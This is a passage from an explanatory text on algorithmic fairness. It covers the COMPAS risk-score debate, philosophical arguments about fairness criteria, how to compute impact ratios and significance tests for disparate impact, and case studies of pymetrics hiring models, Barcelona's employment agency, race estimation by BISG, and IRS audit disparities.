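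Base rates appear to explain much of the gap in false positive rates. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova's equation, given the white base rate and the Black defendants' positive predictive value and false negative rate, yields a false positive rate of 27% for Black defendants instead of 45%, close to the white figure of 23%. This calculation holds the other two rates fixed, but a real tool's rates would probably change too if it scored a different population.

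Later researchers repeatedly reanalyzed the same data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had built its two-year datasets incorrectly. It applied the two-year cut-off correctly to people with no new arrest but not to the others, so it kept too many people who had reoffended. This inflated the base rates and affected the predictive values, but not the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared Hispanic defendants, whom the original argument had largely ignored, with everyone else and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics.

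None of this work could settle the main disagreement, and neither could a million more records of the same kind. They would have made the estimates of both quantities more precise, but ProPublica and Northpointe could still have emphasised different ones. Records of how judges used the scores, or a better measure of crime than arrests, might have changed the argument. The scores are now more than ten years old, and none of these analyses establishes whether Broward County still uses COMPAS.

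### Which criteria does fairness require?

Some researchers concluded that unfairness is unavoidable. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), Richard Berk and colleagues hold that no tool can satisfy every fairness criterion at once, except in trivial cases. This conflict is troubling only if fairness requires what each criterion measures. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long points out that talk of a trade-off assumes this, and he argues that equal false positive rates are not a good measure of fairness.

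Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, made the broadest version of this argument. He considered eleven criteria that compare predictions with outcomes across groups, and argued that none except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. To show this, he described a plainly fair prediction rule and checked which criteria it violates.

In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. The prediction rule uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other rule could be expected to predict as well. Hedden chose the numbers below and assumed that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

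| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The rule violates ten of the eleven criteria, including equal PPV, and satisfies only calibration. A label of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. The base rates are also equal, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the violations. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that their three conditions can be met together when base rates are equal, but their example gave everyone the same score. With these coins, that would mean ignoring the labels.

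The error rates differ because most of room B's coins are hard to call and most of room A's are not. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly warns that unequal error rates are a poor guide to whether an algorithm discriminates. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off whose cases are easy, so two groups can have different error rates even when the tool applies the same standard to each borderline person.

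One objection is that predicting coin flips is harmless, so the predictions can't be unfair. Hedden replies that they could determine who receives prizes or penalties, and the rule still wouldn't treat anyone differently because of their room. He also accepts that rooms are unlike races, since race shapes people's lives and the features that a tool uses, while his rooms have no history and no effect on the coins. But a criterion is necessary for fairness only if every fair rule satisfies it, so a single fair rule that violates it is enough to show that it isn't necessary.

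Critics can still defend a narrower claim. In a summary of one reply, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system. But they argue that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of those. His example differs from those systems because a defendant does not carry a label with the true chance of reoffending. Someone has to choose the features and estimate the risk, and the estimate may be worse for one group than for another. One can also want equal error rates between racial groups without insisting on them between the rooms in Hedden's example.

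Hedden's conclusion is compatible with much of this, because he allows that violating one of the criteria may be evidence of unfairness. For instance, it might be a sign that a tool relies on a proxy for race. But he denies that the violation is itself the unfairness.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman also treats error rates as evidence, but she gives them much more importance. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive value is relevant to what a person should believe, while fairness is usually about what they should do. Her first example is a doctor who thinks a baby is very unlikely to have caught rabies from a bat that got into the house, but recommends treatment because an untreated case would be fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a mistaken conviction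 is much worse than a mistaken finding of liability.

Deciding how to act therefore means weighing one type of error against the other, and Hellman argues that a fair tool should strike the same balance for each group. She compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, which is less demanding than requiring both rates to be equal. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though the county worried more about releasing a dangerous person than about detaining a harmless one when the defendant was Black, and the reverse when the defendant was white.

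Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio depends on who is in each group as well as on the standard the tool applies. To illustrate, she imagines police arresting the first 100 people they meet on the street. Suppose police arrested another 500 people in the invented group with a base rate of 0.5, none of whom posed a risk, and the tool labelled them all low risk. The group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, although nobody already in it was labelled differently.

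Hellman nevertheless thinks an unequal ratio gives officials a reason to investigate. The base rates behind it may be wrong, if police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones. Or they may be accurate but result from earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, then a tool that uses education penalizes them again for having had bad schools. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

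Hedden and Hellman disagree more sharply about calibration. Hedden thinks that if the same score means different things for Black and white people, the tool seems to be treating them differently because of their group. Hellman doubts that unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. In her example, an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, and whether men can complain depends on whether the inaccuracy tends to raise or lower their grades. The example shows that unequal accuracy can help the group it affects. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore calibration, because a score that consistently overstated one group's risk would lead a judge who trusted it to detain members of that group too readily.

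### What the arguments assume

The mathematical results need only imperfect prediction and different base rates, but whether a particular tool meets those conditions, and how large the resulting conflict is, are factual questions. With a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4, base rates of 50% and 48% produce false positive rates of 40% and 37%, a gap that many people would tolerate. Base rates also come from recorded outcomes. If Black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often but police caught Black offenders more often, the proofs would still apply to predictions of arrest, but they would not rule out a tool that predicted crime fairly by all these measures.

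The philosophical arguments also depend on facts. Hedden's coin example can show without data that a criterion isn't always necessary, but whether COMPAS resembles the coins depends on how its inputs relate to race and whether they predict equally well for everyone. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its calculations secret. ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, but Northpointe said in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study, that most of those items played no part in predicting risk. Applying Hellman's worry about compounding injustice to a particular set of records requires evidence that past mistreatment produced the differences in them.

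The harm an error rate does cannot be worked out from the rate alone, because it depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova considered an imaginary policy that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were twelve months longer than the minimum, the false positive rates in ProPublica's data would mean that Black defendants with no new arrest served about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest. In practice, a judge may ignore the score, and a high score may bring help instead of a penalty, as it can with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a different tool that federal probation officers use.

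## Calculating disparate impact from decision records

Calculating disparate impact requires only a record of who applied, which group each person belonged to, and what the employer or its software decided. This makes it easier to measure than the error rates in the COMPAS dispute, for which ProPublica had to find out what defendants did after the county scored them. The arithmetic takes a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to count.

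### From records to an impact ratio

The analyst first has to define the applicant pool, which could be everyone who opened the application form, everyone who submitted it, or everyone who met the minimum requirements. If the job requires a driving licence and fewer members of group B have one, a pool limited to licence holders leaves out that disparity. Even a full list of applicants can mislead if the employer's reputation puts some people off applying. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some legal claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

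The analyst must also decide what counts as selection. Pymetrics's models gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Some employers saw three or five tiers instead. If a tool recommends 60% of each group but "highly recommends" 20% of group A and 10% of group B, the impact ratio is 1.0 for being recommended and 0.5 for being highly recommended. The second ratio is the relevant one for an employer who interviews only people in the top tier.

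The imaginary hiring tool recommended 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.70, which falls short of the four-fifths rule. That rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978. The official wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 may still be evidence of adverse impact if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not be evidence of it if the numbers are small, or if a special recruitment programme has changed who applies. (The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the guidelines in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the calculation works the same way whatever their legal status.)

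A ratio can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. If an employer hires 1.5% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.67, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. If a test passes 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is close to 1, at 0.94, even though the second group fails four times as often.

Small pools also produce low ratios by luck. Suppose ten people from each group apply, and seven from one group and five from the other pass. The ratio is 0.71, but a single different decision would have raised it to 0.86. The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying selection rate:

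z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the selection rate of the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. When two groups have equal underlying rates, chance alone produces a z of 1.96 or more about 5% of the time. By convention, analysts call a gap with a z that large statistically significant.

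If seven of ten applicants are selected from one group and five of ten from the other, z is 0.2/√(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap. For the imaginary hiring tool, z is about 2.1, just above the 1.96 threshold. In very large pools, the test can detect differences that hardly matter. With 10,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 52% and 50%, z is 2.8 but the impact ratio is 0.96. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. That is stricter than the guidelines, under which a ratio above 0.8 can also count as adverse impact.

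Testing many positions will turn up some large gaps by luck. If a tool gave two groups the same chance in each of 1,000 positions, about 50 positions would still have a z of 1.96 or more in either direction. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows for this. The analyst converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the underlying rates were equal, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the limit for the p-value ranked k is 0.05 × k/m. The analyst finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

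Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first three count. The fourth, with a p-value of 0.045, would have counted if it were the only position tested. Under the correction's assumptions, no more than about 5% of the positions that count should be false alarms, on average.

### How pooling changes the answer

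Now suppose that the tool screens for two jobs, each with 400 applicants from each group.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Both jobs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Group B selected | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Lower rate divided by higher | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| z | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |

The pooled figures show perfect parity, but each job has a disparity far too large to be explained by chance. Favourable treatment of group A in job 2 does not help the members of group A who wanted job 1.

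Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If 300 of group A's 400 applicants choose the easier job and 300 of group B's 400 choose the harder one, the pooled selection rates are 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54. An analyst might reasonably ask why the groups tended to apply for different jobs, and whether recruiters steered them, but the tool didn't favour either group within either job.

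### Four million applications to pymetrics

In May 2026, Bommasani, Bana, Creel and two colleagues published the pymetrics study, the largest to apply this calculation to a deployed hiring system. It covers 4.2 million applications that nearly 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing that job for the employer from the gameplay of random people in its database. The models therefore recommended applicants who played like the current staff. On average, they turned down 41.8% of applications.

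In an earlier analysis, pymetrics pooled its results across positions and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under the US standard. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled their results. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
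| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The paper's headline figure for Black applicants, 10.62% of positions, is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The correction implies that only about four of the 82 are false alarms. The true number of false alarms could be somewhat higher, because the test compares each group with whichever group did best, and a group can do best partly by luck, but chance would still not account for most of the 82.

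Grouping positions into broad occupational categories masked adverse impact almost as much as pooling all of them did. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact against them. Only architecture and engineering had combined ratios below the threshold, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that category included no more than ten positions for either group.

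The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, or 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 115,317 and 14.74%. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected racial group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. The 25.87% includes many applications that the models did recommend, so it is not the share they wrongly rejected.

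The figure is a share of applications, although several accounts describe it as the share of Black applicants affected. The headline of Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026), refers to "over 25% of Black applicants", while the article itself correctly refers to applications. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), makes the same mistake as the headline. HR Dive reported the figure correctly. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.70%.

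In the same summary, the researchers wrote that the tools "increase racial bias". Their data can't support that, because it doesn't show how the same employers would have chosen without the tools. Sarah Bana, one of the lead authors, was more careful in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, saying "There is no causal evidence in our paper". She guessed that some of the gameplay acts as a proxy for race. For example, a balloon-popping game measures how much risk players will take, and someone living in poverty may have good reason to take less. She also suspected that many employers' current staff, whom the models learned to imitate, were not very diverse.

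Sex made much less difference than race. There was adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.10%. When race and sex were combined, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 25.87%, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the top group's selection rate, which is the rate the other groups are compared with.

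Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because most applicants did not state their race. They could not count affected applicants who left the question blank, and they had to drop positions with too few answers. They also applied a US standard to applicants worldwide, whose most common city was London. Adverse impact here is a statistical finding, and US law may not apply to many of the positions.

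The researchers had no data on job performance, so they couldn't test whether the games predict it. They could establish the disparity without these data, but an employer would need them to justify it. The researchers also didn't know how recruiters used the recommendations, although they thought an applicant without one was very likely to be rejected, given an average of 2,404 applications per position. Lichtenberg described pymetrics's algorithms as still in use by major employers in May 2026, but the current models may differ from those in the study, whose records end in 2022.

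### Rejection by one model after another

Bommasani and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected every application a person made. Among the 35,712 people who made exactly four applications, 10% got no recommendation. As a rough comparison, if four decisions were independent and each had a 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% of applicants would be rejected all four times. Using the rejection rate of each position for a more exact comparison, the researchers found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. Their often-quoted figure of 4% for people who made ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected every time.

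Part of the explanation is that Pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications to every employer that used the games. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, and someone who applied to two employers sharing a model would get the same score at both.

Applicants might also be rejected repeatedly because the games accurately identified them as unsuited to the work, and the researchers had no performance data to rule this out. But they did find that repeated rejection depended on where people applied. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. In a further simulation, applicants tried a random selection of models related to those they had actually applied to. They needed 25 applications to bring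 the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

In Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, repeated rejection was close to the rate expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues had made the applications similarly appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the excess comes from using a single vendor. Repeated rejection is also a separate problem from disparate impact, because it can happen to members of every group equally, and testing one position at a time will not detect it.

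### Near parity in Barcelona

The August 2026 audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, also found little overall difference between women and men. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's. But Galdón-Clavell found that women did worse at reaching the shortlists the agency sent to employers for better-paid and full-time jobs.

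| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The ratio for the best-paid jobs was above 0.8, but the gap was highly statistically significant, so an auditor who applied only the four-fifths rule would have missed it. The ratio also varied by age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women were shortlisted, a ratio just below 0.8. Among those aged 16 to 25, the ratio was 0.94.

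People aged 55 and over did not appear in the records, although they made up 15.6% of the city's active labour force. An impact ratio can't measure this absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. People in this age group may never have registered, or someone may have removed their records from the dataset. The search platform, TalentClue, lets the agency's staff filter candidates by age and by sex, and the agency kept no record of whether they did.

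Overall parity can mask disparities, and Galdón-Clavell treats these results as proof of that. But part of the contrast comes from comparing parity in hiring with disparities in shortlisting. In shortlisting, women and men differed even before the jobs were divided by salary, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. The hiring figure is also less reliable, since the agency did not systematically collect information about what employers did with its shortlists.

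The gap narrowed, but this is hard to interpret because shortlisting became rarer for everyone, falling from about 18% to about 9%. That alone would have roughly halved a gap in percentage points. But if the numbers of women and men were about equal, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9, so women's chances relative to men's improved. Separate audits of 2017 and 2022 would have reached different conclusions about the same service.

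The findings for some of the smaller groups call for more caution. The audit reports that 3.51% of non-binary candidates (10 of 285) were shortlisted, compared with 11.89% of men. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the 285 could include the same person many times. Significance tests assume that records are independent, so repeated appearances can make a result look more certain than it is. The findings about candidates from outside the European Union are even less reliable, because the paper reports that 0.077% of a group of 242 were forwarded to employers, which would be less than one person.

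None of these figures separates the effect of TalentClue from that of the staff who searched it. The data also lacked candidates' skills, qualifications and work experience, so differences in these could explain some of the shortfall.

### Controlling for other variables

Dividing the Barcelona records by salary is a simple way to control for salary, because it compares people who earn similar amounts. Regression analysis can control for many variables at once, but it requires assumptions about how each one relates to the decision. Either method can reveal a disparity that the overall figures hide, or remove one that they show.

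Suppose that 80 of group B's 100 applicants have a relevant certificate, compared with 50 of group A's 100. The employer selects 80% of A's certificate holders and 40% of A's other applicants, but only 70% and 20% of B's. Both groups have a selection rate of 60%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Controlling for the certificate shows that B's applicants were selected at a lower rate whether or not they had one. The overall rates are equal only because more of B's applicants had this qualification.

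Suppose a tool selects 60% of people with an unbroken work history and 20% of people with a career break, whatever their sex. If 10 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have had a career break, the tool selects 56% of the men and 44% of the women, a ratio of 0.79. The disparity disappears when the analyst controls for career breaks. But the tool puts women at a disadvantage by penalizing career breaks, so controlling for them hides the cause of the gap. If people who have had a break do the job just as well, the employer has no good reason to apply the penalty, and the original ratio is the better measure of disparate impact.

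An analyst can't tell from the arithmetic which of these situations a real employer is in. *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses a company that pays women less than men for equivalent work and defends the gap by showing that it disappears after controlling for performance reviews. That defence fails if the reviews are biased. If the gap arises because men negotiate harder for raises, people who agree on the cause can still disagree about whether the employer should correct the gap.

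Education raises the same problem in Barcelona. Candidates in most of the higher education categories were shortlisted about 40% less often than high-school graduates, and women were a majority in several of those categories. Controlling for education would probably shrink the gap between women and men. Whether to control for it depends on why the more educated candidates were shortlisted less often. Employers may have been filling entry-level jobs for which a degree was no help, or the searches may have screened out capable people as overqualified.

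Every extra control also leaves fewer people in each comparison. In the two-job example, each job had 400 applicants per group and a z of 5.8. If one of those jobs is split into 40 subgroups, with ten applicants from each group and the same selection rates, z falls to 0.9 in every subgroup. An employer could then report truthfully that none of the 40 comparisons was statistically significant. Statisticians can avoid this with methods such as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares people only within subgroups but combines the evidence across them.

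### Why 0.8 is not a legal line

Computer scientists often call the impact ratio "disparate impact" and treat a value below 0.8 as its definition. Watkins and colleagues object that this confuses one regulator's rule of thumb with a body of law. They write that in court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and that judges give more weight to significance tests, although two accepted tests sometimes disagree about the same data. A claimant must also link the disparity to a particular practice, and the employer can then try to justify that practice.

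The US guidelines divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, whereas a widely cited 2015 definition in computing divides by the majority group's rate. If an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the 2015 formula gives 1.5, which does not indicate disparate impact. Under the guidelines, the majority group has an impact ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

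Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to false positive rates, a use that has no basis in the guidelines. The documentation for a toolkit that Pymetrics had published called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

Despite this objection, the impact ratio is an easy way to find positions that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues use it that way, and note that adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Treating the threshold as a target is risky, because an employer who adjusted a tool until every ratio reached 0.81 could still lose in court if the remaining gaps were significant. Even an employer with a ratio of 0.75 could win by showing that the job required what the tool measured.

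## Missing group data and unreliable outcome labels

Many organisations can't calculate an impact ratio because they don't know which group each applicant belongs to. US credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask applicants their race, although they must be able to show that their lending doesn't discriminate by race. Pymetrics did ask, but most applicants left the question blank. Chien and colleagues list missing group data among five practical problems in the US enforcement actions they studied. Error rates also depend on recorded outcomes. These are often missing for people the organisation turned away, and they may not measure what the decision is about.

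### Estimating race from a name and an address

Analysts often fill the gap by estimating race from each person's surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census figures on how common a surname is within each racial group and where members of each group live. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

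Suppose 12% of people are Black. A certain surname is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, and Black people are five times as likely as everyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood. Before an analyst looks at the name or address, the odds that a person is Black are 12 to 88. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, the odds become 12 × 3 × 5 to 88, or 180 to 88, a probability of 67%.

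The multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. This is rarely exactly true, partly because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

The analyst still has to decide what to do with a 67% probability that someone is Black. A common choice is to set a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and treat everyone above it as Black, even though some of them will not be.

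Random mistakes in group labels make a disparity look smaller. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, that 60% of A and 40% of B pass a test, and that the analyst puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their pass rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. The pass rate of the people labelled B is 44%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points instead of 20, and the impact ratio is 0.79 instead of 0.67, just below the 0.8 needed to satisfy the four-fifths rule. An analyst who knew the error rate could recover the true gap by dividing 12 by 0.6, which is one minus twice the error rate.

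BISG's mistakes, however, are not random. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car loan company, and critics pointed to evidence that it exaggerates disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this happens.

In a simple example, 70 members of group A and 30 of group B live in a high-income neighbourhood, while 30 of A and 70 of B live in a low-income one. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An analyst who knows only addresses labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood A and everyone in the low-income one B, and so finds approval rates of 100% and 0%. The 30 members of B whom the analyst mislabels as A are the only members of B who got loans.

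The analyst could instead split each person between the groups, counting everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the right answer here because the lender treats people in the same neighbourhood alike. It fails in another example in the paper, where the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the low-income one.

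| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap using a threshold | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

If the lender favoured A among neighbours, the weighted figure would be too small.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold and weighted methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The public data omit surnames, so they estimated race from location alone. The threshold method overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method understated them. Stricter thresholds increased the overstatement and excluded more people. A 50% threshold left 6.5% of applications unclassified, and a 90% threshold left 63% unclassified.

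### Race and US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records whose tax returns it audits but not taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The team, which included IRS and Treasury researchers, estimated each filer's probability of being Black with a version of BISG that also uses first names.

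They then calculated the disparity in two ways that they expected to err in opposite directions. The first weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black. It underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other people with similar names and addresses. The second fits a straight line to the audit rate as that probability rises, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. It overestimates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits, perhaps because they tend to be poorer. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. To check, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that both conditions held there.

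By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Returns from four other years between 2010 and 2018 gave similar results.

Most of the disparity was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, while the gap among taxpayers who didn't claim the credit was at most 0.18 percentage points. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits concerning the credit, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

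Disparate treatment is an unlikely explanation, because software chose most of these returns and race was not one of its inputs. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at each level of unpaid tax, so differences in the amount owed don't fully explain the disparity either.

To look for the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random for research audits. They simulated choosing 1.45% of claimants' returns for audit, the real rate, and varied the goal of the selection.

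| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| By the IRS, for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total unpaid tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Looking for overclaimed credits produces a disparity much like the real one, but looking for all unpaid tax reverses it. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't qualify, which leads to a large overclaimed credit. Lower marriage rates may contribute, because an unmarried partner often can't claim the other partner's child. The claimants who owed the most tax were mainly hiding substantial business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

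The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so these simulations are only indirect evidence about its software. But public documents describe the main selection program, the Dependent Database, as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits, which fits the explanation. That goal probably accounts for only part of the disparity, which was larger than actual overclaims would have produced. Missing data may account for some of the rest. The program uses official records to check whether a child is the taxpayer's, and those records more often lack the father's details for Black and Hispanic families.

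Aiming audits at total unpaid tax instead of credits would also take more time from trained examiners. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. In simulations, audits aimed at total unpaid tax found about $4,200 more per return than those aimed at credits, far more than the extra cost.

Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress that the agency's internal work had validated the study's general findings. He promised far fewer audits focused on credits and said the IRS had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before.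 A new scoring model within the Dependent Database had largely replaced the old one, and the IRS was also testing a model aimed at business expenses.

As of May 2025, the IRS had no results on whether the racial disparity had fallen, and it had set no target for reducing it. The drop in audits does not show whether the disparity fell. If the IRS halved the number of audits but chose returns in the same way, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be audited at about three to four times the rate of other claimants.

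More recent news suggests that the costlier kind of audit has become harder to carry out. *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News) reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

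The IRS could avoid estimating race by asking taxpayers for it, as the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) recommended. But Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the tax study, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary. People who answer may also differ from people who don't.

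### When cost stands in for illness

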